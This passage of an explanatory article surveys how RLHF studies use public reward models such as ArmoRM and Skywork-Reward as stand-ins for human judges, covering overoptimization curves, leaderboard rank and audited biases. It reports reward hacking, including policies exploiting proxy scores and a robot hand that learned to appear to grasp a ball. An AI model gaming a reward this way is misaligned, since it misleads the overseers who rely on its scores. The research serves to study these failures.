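# Public reward models used as the gold standard in RLHF research

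## How a reward model came to stand in for human judges

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's comparisons of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but nobody can write down a formula for one, such as summarising a post or answering an open question. The method requires many human judgments, yet many studies of RLHF involve no people. Instead, the researchers use a published reward model, which gives a numerical score to a response, and treat its scores as human opinion. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but any mistake in the reward model is treated as correct within the experiment.

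### From comparisons to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by showing contractors two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer. Each answer produces a preference pair, made up of two pieces of behaviour (in work on language, two responses to the same prompt) and a label marking the better one.

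A pair supplies only an order, and a learning algorithm needs a number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, gets from one to the other. In the version that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, each item i has a hidden strength p_i, and the probability that a judge picks i over j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, turns this into

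P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))).

If two responses have equal r, the model predicts that judges will choose each one half the time. If one response's r is higher by 1, the model predicts that judges will choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

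A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score r. Engineers train it by adjusting its weights to make the choices in their preference pairs as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the preferred response, r_l is the score of the other, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would change no prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary.

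InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, is an example of the whole pipeline. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good answers. Contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking yields between six and 36 preference pairs, and the team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters (6B) on these pairs. Finally, they optimized the fine-tuned language model, called the policy, against the reward model using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that shifts the policy step by step towards responses with higher scores.

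Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to get high scores, and it doesn't change the policy. The policy generates n responses, and the researcher keeps the one with the highest score. This method can compete with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, the best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a question-answering model that browses the web, did better than the reinforcement-learning version.

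Either way, the output moves away from what the original policy would have produced, and KL divergence measures how far. It is the average, over responses from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Restricting a policy to the 1% of its responses that pass some test gives a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-n gives log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.6 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

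A reward model is only a proxy for the people who labelled its training data, and optimizing a policy too hard against it makes the output worse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured this by training policies to summarise Reddit posts, with optimization against the reward model ranging from light to heavy. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more, human preference fell below the reward model's prediction, and at the far end the model's scores correlated negatively with human preference. Researchers call it overoptimization when the proxy score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

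### The price of a curve

That experiment traced the effect for one reward model. It left open how far one can optimize against a reward model before quality falls, and whether a larger reward model or more data would move the peak. Answering these questions requires a new curve for every model size and every quantity of data, and Stiennon and colleagues had already spent thousands of labeller hours on a training set of roughly 65,000 comparisons.

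With 2,500 comparisons, the standard error is roughly one percentage point, which is only just small enough to tell a policy that wins 52% of its comparisons from one that wins 50%. A curve made of ten such measurements takes 25,000 judgments, and three curves would take more than that whole dataset held. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wrote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that they left out human judges because accurate estimates of preference take many labels. Small effects increase the number needed, and so do the many measurements required for curve-fitting.

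Partial substitutes for human judges already existed. Christiano and colleagues had run some experiments with a "synthetic oracle", a program that answered each query by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. This worked because the games had scores and the robot tasks had explicit reward functions, which essays lack. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes another approach. Human checks on a policy during training were slow and expensive, so the team split its human preference pairs in half, trained one set of reward models on each half, optimized policies against the first set and scored them with the second. The two sets' scores agreed early in training and then diverged, with the second set scoring the policies lower. The team did not treat this test as conclusive, because both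 sets of models might make the same mistakes.

### The synthetic setup

Gao and colleagues went further and treated a reward model's scores as true quality. They called this model the "gold-standard" reward model, though "reference model" is a plainer name for a reward model used this way. They chose the 6B reward model from InstructGPT.

1. A starting policy, which was a GPT-3 model with 1.2B parameters in the main runs, generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT-style prompts.
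2. The reference model scored both responses in a pair, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 pairs this way and held back 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the remaining pairs.
4. They optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, by PPO or by best-of-n. The reference model had no part in this step.
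5. The reference model scored the responses that came out, and the researchers plotted those scores against KL divergence.

The labels in step 2 were perfectly consistent, unlike human labels, because the response with the higher score always won, whether its lead was 0.01 or 3. (Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random and got noisier results.) InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well the reference model represented those contractors. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%.

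Automatic scoring also allowed measurements that human judges could not supply. The best-of-n estimator considers every subset of size n in a large pool of responses, so one pool works for many values of n, but it needs a true-quality score for the losing responses as well as the winner. Gao and colleagues used values of n up to 60,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

As optimization against the proxy proceeded, the reference score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same pattern with human judges.

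### Two formulas

Gao and colleagues measured distance as d = √KL, a choice suggested by the earlier finding in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward rose almost linearly with √KL. For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change while reward grows in proportion to it, so reward should grow in proportion to √KL.

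For best-of-n, the reference score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here R is the average reference score, shifted so that the starting policy gets 0 and scaled by the reference model's standard deviation. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method, and both could vary with the proxy's size and training data.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that starts at the origin with slope α, peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or roughly the best of 150 responses, with a gain of one standard deviation. The gain falls back to zero at 16 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve bends down more gradually because a logarithm grows more slowly than d. Its slope is infinite at the origin, and Gao and colleagues concede that the formula probably fails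 there. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

The constant α governs how fast true quality improves at the start, and β turns the curve downwards. Suppose a proxy's score is true quality plus random noise. Picking the highest scores then selects partly for lucky noise, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy score. If noise and quality are normally distributed and vary equally, only half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the size of this loss. They attribute β to optimization carrying responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. β shrank smoothly as proxies grew, while in reinforcement learning α barely depended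 on proxy size. When Leo Gao presented the work on a forum, as leogao, in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a commenter doubted that the effects separate so neatly. The reply defended the separation for the pure-noise case and agreed that the rest is blurry.

The best-of-n formula has stronger evidence. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000, so its fit there was a real prediction. The logarithm in the other formula has less support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same equation fits methods that train on preference pairs without a proxy reward model, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of reference scores. But a quadratic in d had about the same error, so those data do not favor the logarithm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*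 (2026) repeats the design with a 70B public reward model as the reference and reports a good fit for a square-root-logarithmic form.

In the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL cannot be used to compare amounts of optimization across the two methods. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs did barely better than chance. A 6B policy started from a higher score than a 1.2B one and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning, a common safeguard, improved the reference score no more than stopping early would have, though Gao and colleagues were less confident in this result because it seemed sensitive to training settings.

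### Labeller and yardstick

The reference model is used twice in this design. In step 2, its scores determine which response in each pair is labelled better, and therefore what the proxies learn. In step 5, its scores serve as the measure of how good the optimized policy is.

Gao and colleagues used one model both to label the training data and to judge the results, but a study can separate these jobs. Anthropic's split-data experiment used human labels and judged the results with a second set of reward models. The 2024 study of direct alignment methods, which don't train a proxy reward model, used GPT-4 as the judge. In ordinary RLHF, people label the data and may or may not judge the final result.

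An appendix to Gao and colleagues' paper gives an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten responses, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. This is the usual answer, and the reference model gave it 0.48. Of 30,000 responses, the proxy scored a pompous definition of a pothole highest, and the reference model gave that 0.55, so by its measure the answer had improved. If the two responses had formed a training pair, the reference model would also have labelled the pothole answer as the better one for the proxies to learn from. Scores on a single question are noisy, and clear trends appear only in averages over many questions. Still, the experiment could not identify the pothole answer as an error, because it defined error as disagreement with the reference model.

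### What the setup leaves out

The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is that their experiment captures the mismatch between a proxy and the labels it trained on, but not the mismatch between those labels and what people want. Labellers sometimes choose an option that only looks right, and the paper's example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. In a reply under the forum post, an author lists three gaps in real RLHF: between the data a reward model trained on and the responses it later scores, between that data and what the reward model learned from it, and between the data and human intent. The last gap is zero by definition in the synthetic setup. leogao thought it plausible that this gap accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective for an AI system.

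They also warn that the results might not transfer to real settings, for instance because reward models correlate substantially with one another. One plausible reason is that the reference model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture, which may lead them to make similar mistakes. A proxy could then imitate the reference model more easily than it could imitate a person, and the experiment would understate how badly a proxy for real people fails. The bias may not always run in that direction, and the experiment has no human labels to measure it.

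Gao and colleagues reported curves only from the InstructGPT setting, although they saw similar-looking results with WebGPT. Their policies were also too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they expect that their formulas may break down for systems that can. They listed validating the synthetic setting itself as future work.

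## Which public models serve as the reference, and how they are chosen

The reference model that Gao and colleagues used belonged to OpenAI, and nobody outside the company could download it. Researchers who wanted to repeat or extend the experiment needed another model to stand in for the human judges. They chose from reward models that other groups had published, and they usually justified the choice in one line by saying that the model ranked high on a leaderboard or was larger than the proxies. Neither fact is much evidence of how well a model represents people.

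### From a private model to public checkpoints

Companies with large models of their own could still build their own references. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) studies how to learn more from each comparison, with Google's small Gemini Nano as the learner. The researchers made their reference from the much larger Gemini Pro by adding a layer that outputs one score and training the whole network on Anthropic's published comparisons. The reference matched the human choice on 75.5% of the helpfulness test pairs and 74.8% of the harmlessness pairs. Gao and colleagues had mostly labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred. This team instead drew the preferred response at random using the Bradley-Terry probability, which they compare to consulting a pool of raters rather than one person.

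Academic groups used public models as the reference. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) kept Gao's design and used a 7B reward model from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. The AlpacaFarm team had trained the model on human preferences. It was still about five times bigger than the largest proxy in the study, which had 1.3B parameters.

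In 2024 RewardBench gave researchers a new way to choose a reference model. It has a public leaderboard and a test set of 2,985 prompts, each with two responses, one of which its makers marked as better. A reward model passes an item by giving that response the higher score. The model's overall score is an average over categories: ordinary chat, hard chat questions with misleading answers, safety, and reasoning.

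Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, chose StarlingRM-34B because it had the best RewardBench results at the time. They trained a 7B policy against each of their proxy reward functions, which they wrote by hand from features such as length, repetition and relevance to the question. They used StarlingRM-34B only for evaluation, scoring each policy's answers to 805 test prompts every 500 steps. StarlingRM-34B stood in for human judgment, but it was trained on Nectar, a dataset whose preferences came from AI systems.

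Sun and van der Schaar (2024) also cited RewardBench in *InverseRLignment*, but they used small reference models to test whether a policy could learn from good example answers without preference pairs. For harmlessness, a reward model built on GPT-2 large scored a GPT-2 policy. For helpfulness, RM-Gemma-2B scored a Gemma policy that also had 2B parameters. The researchers also used GPT-4 as an outside judge.

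In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) returned to the full design, in which one model both provides the labels and evaluates the results. Each proxy was the same size as its policy. For proxies with 1B or 1.5B parameters, the reference was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, from the Chinese developer Skywork AI, which they describe as one of the top models of its kind on RewardBench. For proxies of 2.8B and 3B, they switched to GPT-4.1 Nano, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, reasoning that the reference has to be more capable than the proxy. They also used the reference's judgements to choose the settings for every method they compared.

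ArmoRM, another public 8B reward model, seems to be chosen less often for the combined role, and none of these studies uses it for both purposes. Researchers more often use only part of it. ArmoRM produces separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness and honesty, and *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses these scores as the preferences to be learned. Its main experiments use helpfulness and honesty, and further ones use coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers excluded six language models that had been involved in the datasets behind the attributes. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) uses ArmoRM to score candidate rewrites during a search. Because the search optimizes ArmoRM's score, ArmoRM is a proxy there, not a reference.

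| Study | Reference model | Role | Size against the proxy | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | InstructGPT reward model, 6B (private) | Both | Proxies of 3M to 3B | Human labels cost too much |
| Coste and colleagues | AlpacaFarm human-preference model, 7B | Both | Proxies up to 1.3B | Follows Gao's design, with a much larger reference |
| *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* | Model built on Gemini Pro (private) | Both | Far larger than the Gemini Nano learner | Size |
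| Kim and Seo | StarlingRM-34B | Yardstick | Hand-written proxies; 7B policy | Best on RewardBench |
| Sun and van der Schaar | GPT-2 large harmlessness model; RM-Gemma-2B | Yardstick | Policies: GPT-2; Gemma 2B | High RewardBench performance |
| Ono and colleagues, smaller proxies | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Both | Proxies of 1B and 1.5B | Among the top models on RewardBench |
| Ono and colleagues, larger proxies | GPT-4.1 Nano | Both | Proxies of 2.8B and 3B; reference size undisclosed | Must be more capable than the proxy |
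| *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* | Single attributes of ArmoRM, 8B | Source of the preferences | No proxy reward model | Helpfulness and honesty are standard attributes in alignment work |

Some public reference models are larger, such as the 70B model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward is one example of that size.

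### How ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward work

ArmoRM and the first Skywork-Reward models came out within months of each other in 2024. They have the same purpose and very different outputs.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM. Its developers started with a finished reward model, which had Llama 3 8B as its base and ordinary Bradley-Terry training. They ran their data through this network and saved what came out just before the final score, a long list of numbers h(x, y) for each prompt x and response y. They then trained only a new last layer, by linear regression on an ordinary processor. This layer has 19 outputs, and each one predicts a rating on a single attribute:

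r_k(x, y) = w_k · h(x, y), for k = 1 to 19.

A second component, the gate, reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute should count. The final score is the weighted sum

R(x, y) = g_1(x) r_1(x, y) + … + g_19(x) r_19(x, y).

In an invented example with two attributes, response A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for honesty, and response B scores 0.6 and 0.9. If a prompt leads the gate to weight helpfulness at 0.9 and honesty at 0.1, A scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, B scores higher, 0.81 to 0.59. A study that uses ArmoRM as its reference therefore needs to specify whether the reference is the gated total or one attribute, because the two can rank the same pair in opposite ways.

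ArmoRM's attributes come from rating datasets such as HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 produced the UltraFeedback ratings, so an experiment that treats ArmoRM's honesty attribute as the truth is largely using an imitation of GPT-4's ratings. ArmoRM's developers presented it as a cheap substitute for GPT-4 in labelling work, and it scored higher on RewardBench than GPT-4 used as a judge.

Skywork-Reward is simpler. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replaced the last layer of two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it, with one that outputs a single number. They trained the whole network for two passes over the data with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. None of the seven other loss functions they tried on the 27B model gave a better overall RewardBench score. Their main effort went into choosing the data, which they cut from about 378,000 preference pairs to 81,973.

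Skywork's 8B model (v0.2) and ArmoRM score responses on different scales, which matters to anyone who swaps one for the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for studying the inner workings of reward models, compares them on several hundred RewardBench pairs. The average gap between the better and the worse response was 4 to 10 units for Skywork's model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 4 means a 98% chance that the higher-scoring response wins, while a gap of 0.10 means 52.5%. The scale makes no difference if researchers always label the higher-scoring response as the better one. But if they sample labels from these probabilities, as the Gemini team did, ArmoRM's labels would be nearly random unless they rescaled the scores first.

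### ArmoRM's part in Skywork's training data

ArmoRM supplied the labels for most of the preference pairs used to train Skywork-Reward, so neither model is an independent check on results that depend on the other.

Those pairs come from Magpie, a set of datasets that contain no human writing. A chat model receives only the opening markers of a conversation, writes a plausible user question, and then answers it. ArmoRM scores five answers to each question, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. Of the 81,973 pairs in Skywork's training set, 59,539 (73%) came from Magpie. People annotated the two datasets that supplied another 13,930 pairs (17%), and GPT-4 labelled the remaining 8,504 (10%).

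Liu and colleagues also used ArmoRM to help choose which Magpie pairs to include. They rated each pair by the average of ArmoRM's scores for its two responses, then kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of everything else. Each pair's label records which response ArmoRM scored higher. For nearly three quarters of its training data, Skywork-Reward is therefore itself a proxy reward model with ArmoRM as the reference.

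While sorting the pairs, Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often gave higher scores to answers from the 8B version of Llama 3 than to answers from the 70B versions of Llama 3 and 3.1. They suspected a bias in ArmoRM, so they subtracted 0.1 from every score in the 8B subset and 0.05 from every score in one of the 70B subsets, without tuning either value. The adjustment changed which pairs they selected, and only 42 from the 8B subset remained. It could not change a label, since both responses in a pair lost the same amount. If the same bias affects how ArmoRM compares two answers to one question, it went into Skywork-Reward uncorrected.

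The safety data has a smaller loop of the same kind. WildGuardMix, one of the human-annotated datasets, records whether a prompt is harmful and whether a response refuses it. Liu and colleagues turned these records into pairs by rule, preferring refusal for harmful prompts and compliance for harmless ones. Adding all the hardest pairs hurt the model's general performance, so they kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their model had judged correctly. The final model therefore never trained on the hard safety cases that the earlier version got wrong.

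The v0.2 release that Ono and colleagues used was trained on almost the same data. The RewardBench team warned Skywork that about 5,000 prompts in one Magpie subset might overlap with the benchmark's questions. Skywork removed those pairs, which left about 77,000, and retrained. ArmoRM's share of the labels fell only slightly, to roughly 70%.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a second generation of eight models, from 0.6B to 8B parameters, trained on 26 million pairs. The cleaned 80K set was the seed for this collection. Its original labels have less influence on these models, because human annotators checked part of the seed data under a strict protocol and language models labelled further pairs using those human verdicts as examples. An automatic stage then expanded the collection, with a reward model from the earlier stage helping to decide which existing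 labels to keep.

### What leaderboard rank measures

Rank on RewardBench is the most common reason in the table above for choosing a reference model. This is a good reason only if models that score higher are also better at labelling data and as a standard for evaluation.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations, directly tested reward models as labellers. One policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each of nine well-known reward models scored all of them. The researchers used each reward model's scores to build a set of preference pairs, with the top-scoring response as the preferred one. They trained a copy of the policy on each set with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate proxy reward model. They then put the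 nine resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see two anonymous answers and vote for one. Over six days in September 2024, they collected 12,190 votes on these models and three unmodified ones.

Six of the nine reward models also appear in the RewardBench results that Liu and colleagues published, so readers can compare the two sets of numbers side by side. The Arena score uses the same kind of scale as a chess rating.

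| Reward model that labelled the pairs | RewardBench score | Arena score of the resulting policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 1172 (1163–1180) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.4 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
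| None (the original policy) | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |

The three models with the highest RewardBench scores produced policies that people liked no better than the original. The lowest-scoring model of the six produced the best policy among them. Frick and colleagues' own analysis also found that, among top models, RewardBench score correlated negatively with human preference for the resulting policy. The best policy overall came from Athene-RM-70B and reached 1216, 38 points above the original. That lead corresponds to winning about 55% of votes, so even the best labeller produced only a modest improvement.

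Frick and colleagues name the main limits of this evidence. They tried one policy and one training method, DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses and so gives a policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model's mistakes than PPO does. Nine models are few for estimating a correlation. The test also used the first release of the Skywork models, and v0.2 might have done a little better. Still, the experiment is close to what a labeller does in a synthetic study, and although the policy learned from Skywork-Reward's labels, human voters saw no improvement.

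Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of policies optimized against the reward models. They recommend test pairs whose responses differ mainly in correctness, many comparisons across a wide range of responses, and responses from a variety of models. They also warn against tuning a benchmark to predict overoptimization alone, because benchmarks that predicted it extremely well were worse at predicting some other kinds of performance.

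Skywork's developers reached a similar view about RewardBench, whose leaderboard they had led. In 2024 they found that further filtering of their data raised the 27B model's score from 93.8 to 96.3, but they held the improved models back, partly because they could not tell whether the gain was real or due to overfitting to the benchmark. In 2025 Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer benchmarks. Scores rose together across the whole range, but above about 80 on RewardBench, a higher score no longer reliably meant better results on the other benchmarks. This fits with the negative correlation Frick found, since Frick tested only strong models. RewardBench can separate a poor reward model from a decent one, but researchers who choose a reference by rank are choosing among the top models, where rank is a poor guide to performance on other benchmarks.

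Small choices in scoring can also move a model up or down. ArmoRM's paper gives its RewardBench score as 89.0, while Skywork's first paper gives 90.8. The category scores are identical, but the lower figure also includes, at half weight, a fifth category of older preference datasets, on which ArmoRM scored 74.3. The plain reward model that ArmoRM started from scored 74.6 on that category, so ArmoRM's new last layer, which raised its score on hard chat questions by 11 points, did not improve its score on the older data.

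A reward model's rank also doesn't show whether it suits a particular task. Ono and colleagues ran most of their experiments on summaries of Reddit posts. RewardBench's main categories are chat, safety and reasoning, and the eleven task types in Skywork's Magpie data include mathematics, coding and advice but not summarisation. Half of that data is mathematics. The model may still judge summaries well.

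Repeating an experiment with a second highly ranked reference may also provide little independent evidence. In a 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were descended directly or indirectly from the first Skywork-Reward models or had been trained on very similar data. Two references picked from the top of that list would probably share many preferences, some of them inherited from ArmoRM.

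Frick and colleagues also tested reward models more directly, by measuring how often each one preferred the same response as the human voter in 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes, excluding ties. StarlingRM-34B matched the voter 62.9% of the time. The 2025 Skywork paper reports 60.6% for ArmoRM, 62.2% for the 8B Skywork v0.2 model and 67.7% for GPT-4o on the same test. Guessing would score 50%. StarlingRM-34B had dropped out of the list of leading RewardBench models by October 2024, but it predicted votes about as well as the models that replaced it.

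In Frick's experiment, a reward model's agreement with votes was the best single predictor of how much people liked the resulting policy, but an imprecise one. InternLM2-20B-Reward agreed with voters slightly more often than the OffsetBias model did (61.0% against 59.2%), yet its policy finished 27 points lower.

### What size guarantees

One reason to choose a large reference model is that the proxy should not be able to copy it perfectly, just as a reward model cannot copy people perfectly. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* argues explicitly that because Gemini Pro is far larger than Gemini Nano, the simulated people choose in a more complex way than the learner can represent. This is a sensible condition for the experiment, but a large reference can still represent human opinion poorly.

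Frick's results include three pairs of reward models from the same developer at different sizes. For InternLM2, the 7B version produced a clearly better policy than the 20B version (1204 against 1173). For Skywork, the 8B and 27B versions were level. For Athene, the 70B version beat the 8B version by 7 points, within the margin of error. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine, produced the lowest-scoring policy. Size was a somewhat better predictor on a separate test in which the reward models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. The larger InternLM2 and Athene models scored higher than their smaller versions, but the 27B Skywork model was right 56% of the time and the 8B model 61%.

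Four of the second-generation Skywork models share a training set and a base family, Qwen3, so comparing them shows the effect of size. Their agreement with human votes rises from 65.3% at 0.6B to 67.6% at 1.7B, 69.5% at 4B and 70.6% at 8B. Even the 0.6B model agrees with voters more often than the previous year's 8B and 27B Skywork models, at 62.2% and 63.6%, so on this measure better data helped more than a thirteenfold increase in size. The 0.6B model does worse on other tests. Its RewardBench score, 85.2, is far below those of the two older models, and on RewardBench 2, a harder successor, it scored 61.3 against 71.8 for the older 8B model. These figures are the developer's own measurements.

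Ono and colleagues' switch shows how loosely researchers apply the size rule. Their 8B Skywork reference was still more than two and a half times as large as the 3B proxy when they replaced it with GPT-4.1 Nano, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. They said they chose the new reference for its capability, but they give no measurement showing that it judges summaries better than the Skywork model does. Because they used different references for small and large proxies, a difference between the two sets of results could reflect either the proxy's size or the reference's preferences.

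## Errors and biases measured in these models

Like RewardBench, an audit compares the scores a reward model gives to pairs of responses. In some pairs, one response is right and the other is wrong. In others, the responses differ in one feature, such as length, a hedging phrase or a pronoun, so a consistent gap in scores suggests that the feature affects them. Audits from 2026 cover two of the models described above, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 ("Skywork v0.2" below) and ArmoRM, and some newer Skywork models. An audit from 2024 covers models that researchers relied on earlier.

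### Evaluators that did worse than guessing

*Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, September 2024) tested ten reward models, most of them common in earlier alignment studies, on Anthropic's published comparisons. The team first cleaned the data because many labels looked wrong. They asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better and kept the pair only if at least three answers agreed. They also dropped pairs with empty or identical responses and pairs whose preferred response was toxic. In the harmlessness test set, 1,284 of about 2,300 pairs remained, and GPT-4 disagreed with the original label on 485 of those (38%).

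A reward model based on the open language model GPT-J chose the better response in 45.3% of these harmlessness pairs. With 1,284 pairs, a result that far below 50% is unlikely to be chance. The same model scored 66.1% on the first of three helpfulness sets. Beaver-7B scored 61.8% on harmlessness but only 25.4% on the first helpfulness set, where it usually preferred the worse response. It scored 65.7% and 62.1% on the other two helpfulness sets. StarlingRM-34B, which Kim and Seo later used as their standard, scored highest on every set, with 77.3% on harmlessness and 80.5% on the first helpfulness set.

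Accuracy here means agreement with GPT-4. That may favor StarlingRM-34B, which was trained on preferences from AI systems, but the team also had three postgraduates score responses from a 7B policy. GPT-J's scores followed theirs poorly, while StarlingRM-34B's followed them reasonably well. The team plotted averages over five groups of responses per test set, so the comparison gives little evidence about single responses.

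One study trained policies by PPO against four reward models of about 7B parameters, and annotators compared the policies' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The policy trained against Starling-7B won 80% of its comparisons and lost 2%, while the one trained against Beaver-7B won 51% and lost 25%. Accuracy clearly mattered among these reward models, which varied widely in accuracy, whereas Frick and colleagues compared only strong models.

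More recent reference models don't fail this badly. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models and studied five in depth. The five included Skywork v0.2 and ArmoRM, chosen partly because they had the most downloads of any dedicated reward models in the group (about 77,000 and 42,000 in 30 days). On 1,183 pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, Skywork v0.2 scored the safe response higher 92.2% of the time and ArmoRM 84.8%. Both did worst on the 161 pairs about discrimination, where the rates were 85.7% and 76.4%. The remaining errors in such models are mostly narrower than GPT-J's, and a general accuracy score can hide them.

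### Length and formatting

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for several narrow biases. Three are second-generation Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The others are an 8B model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, a small network. The paper did not test Skywork v0.2, and the second-generation Skywork models were trained on a much larger dataset, so the results are only indirect evidence about v0.2.

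To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each problem they collected a correct solution (about 171 words on average), an incorrect one (about 184), and a padded version of the correct one (about 477). A model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded. The first two columns of figures below give the results. The other two are for tests described in the next two subsections.

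| Reward model | Correct solution beats incorrect one | Same, with correct solution padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
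| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |

The DeBERTa model shows the familiar bias towards long answers. It could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it scored the padded correct solution higher 84% of the time. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues interpret the new bias as overcorrection.

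One objection is that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the padded versions and may have added mistakes, which would justify a lower score. The researchers' attempt to repair the bias helps to test this. They recorded the list of numbers h that each reward model computes just before its final score, averaged h over padded solutions and over short ones, and took the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from every response:

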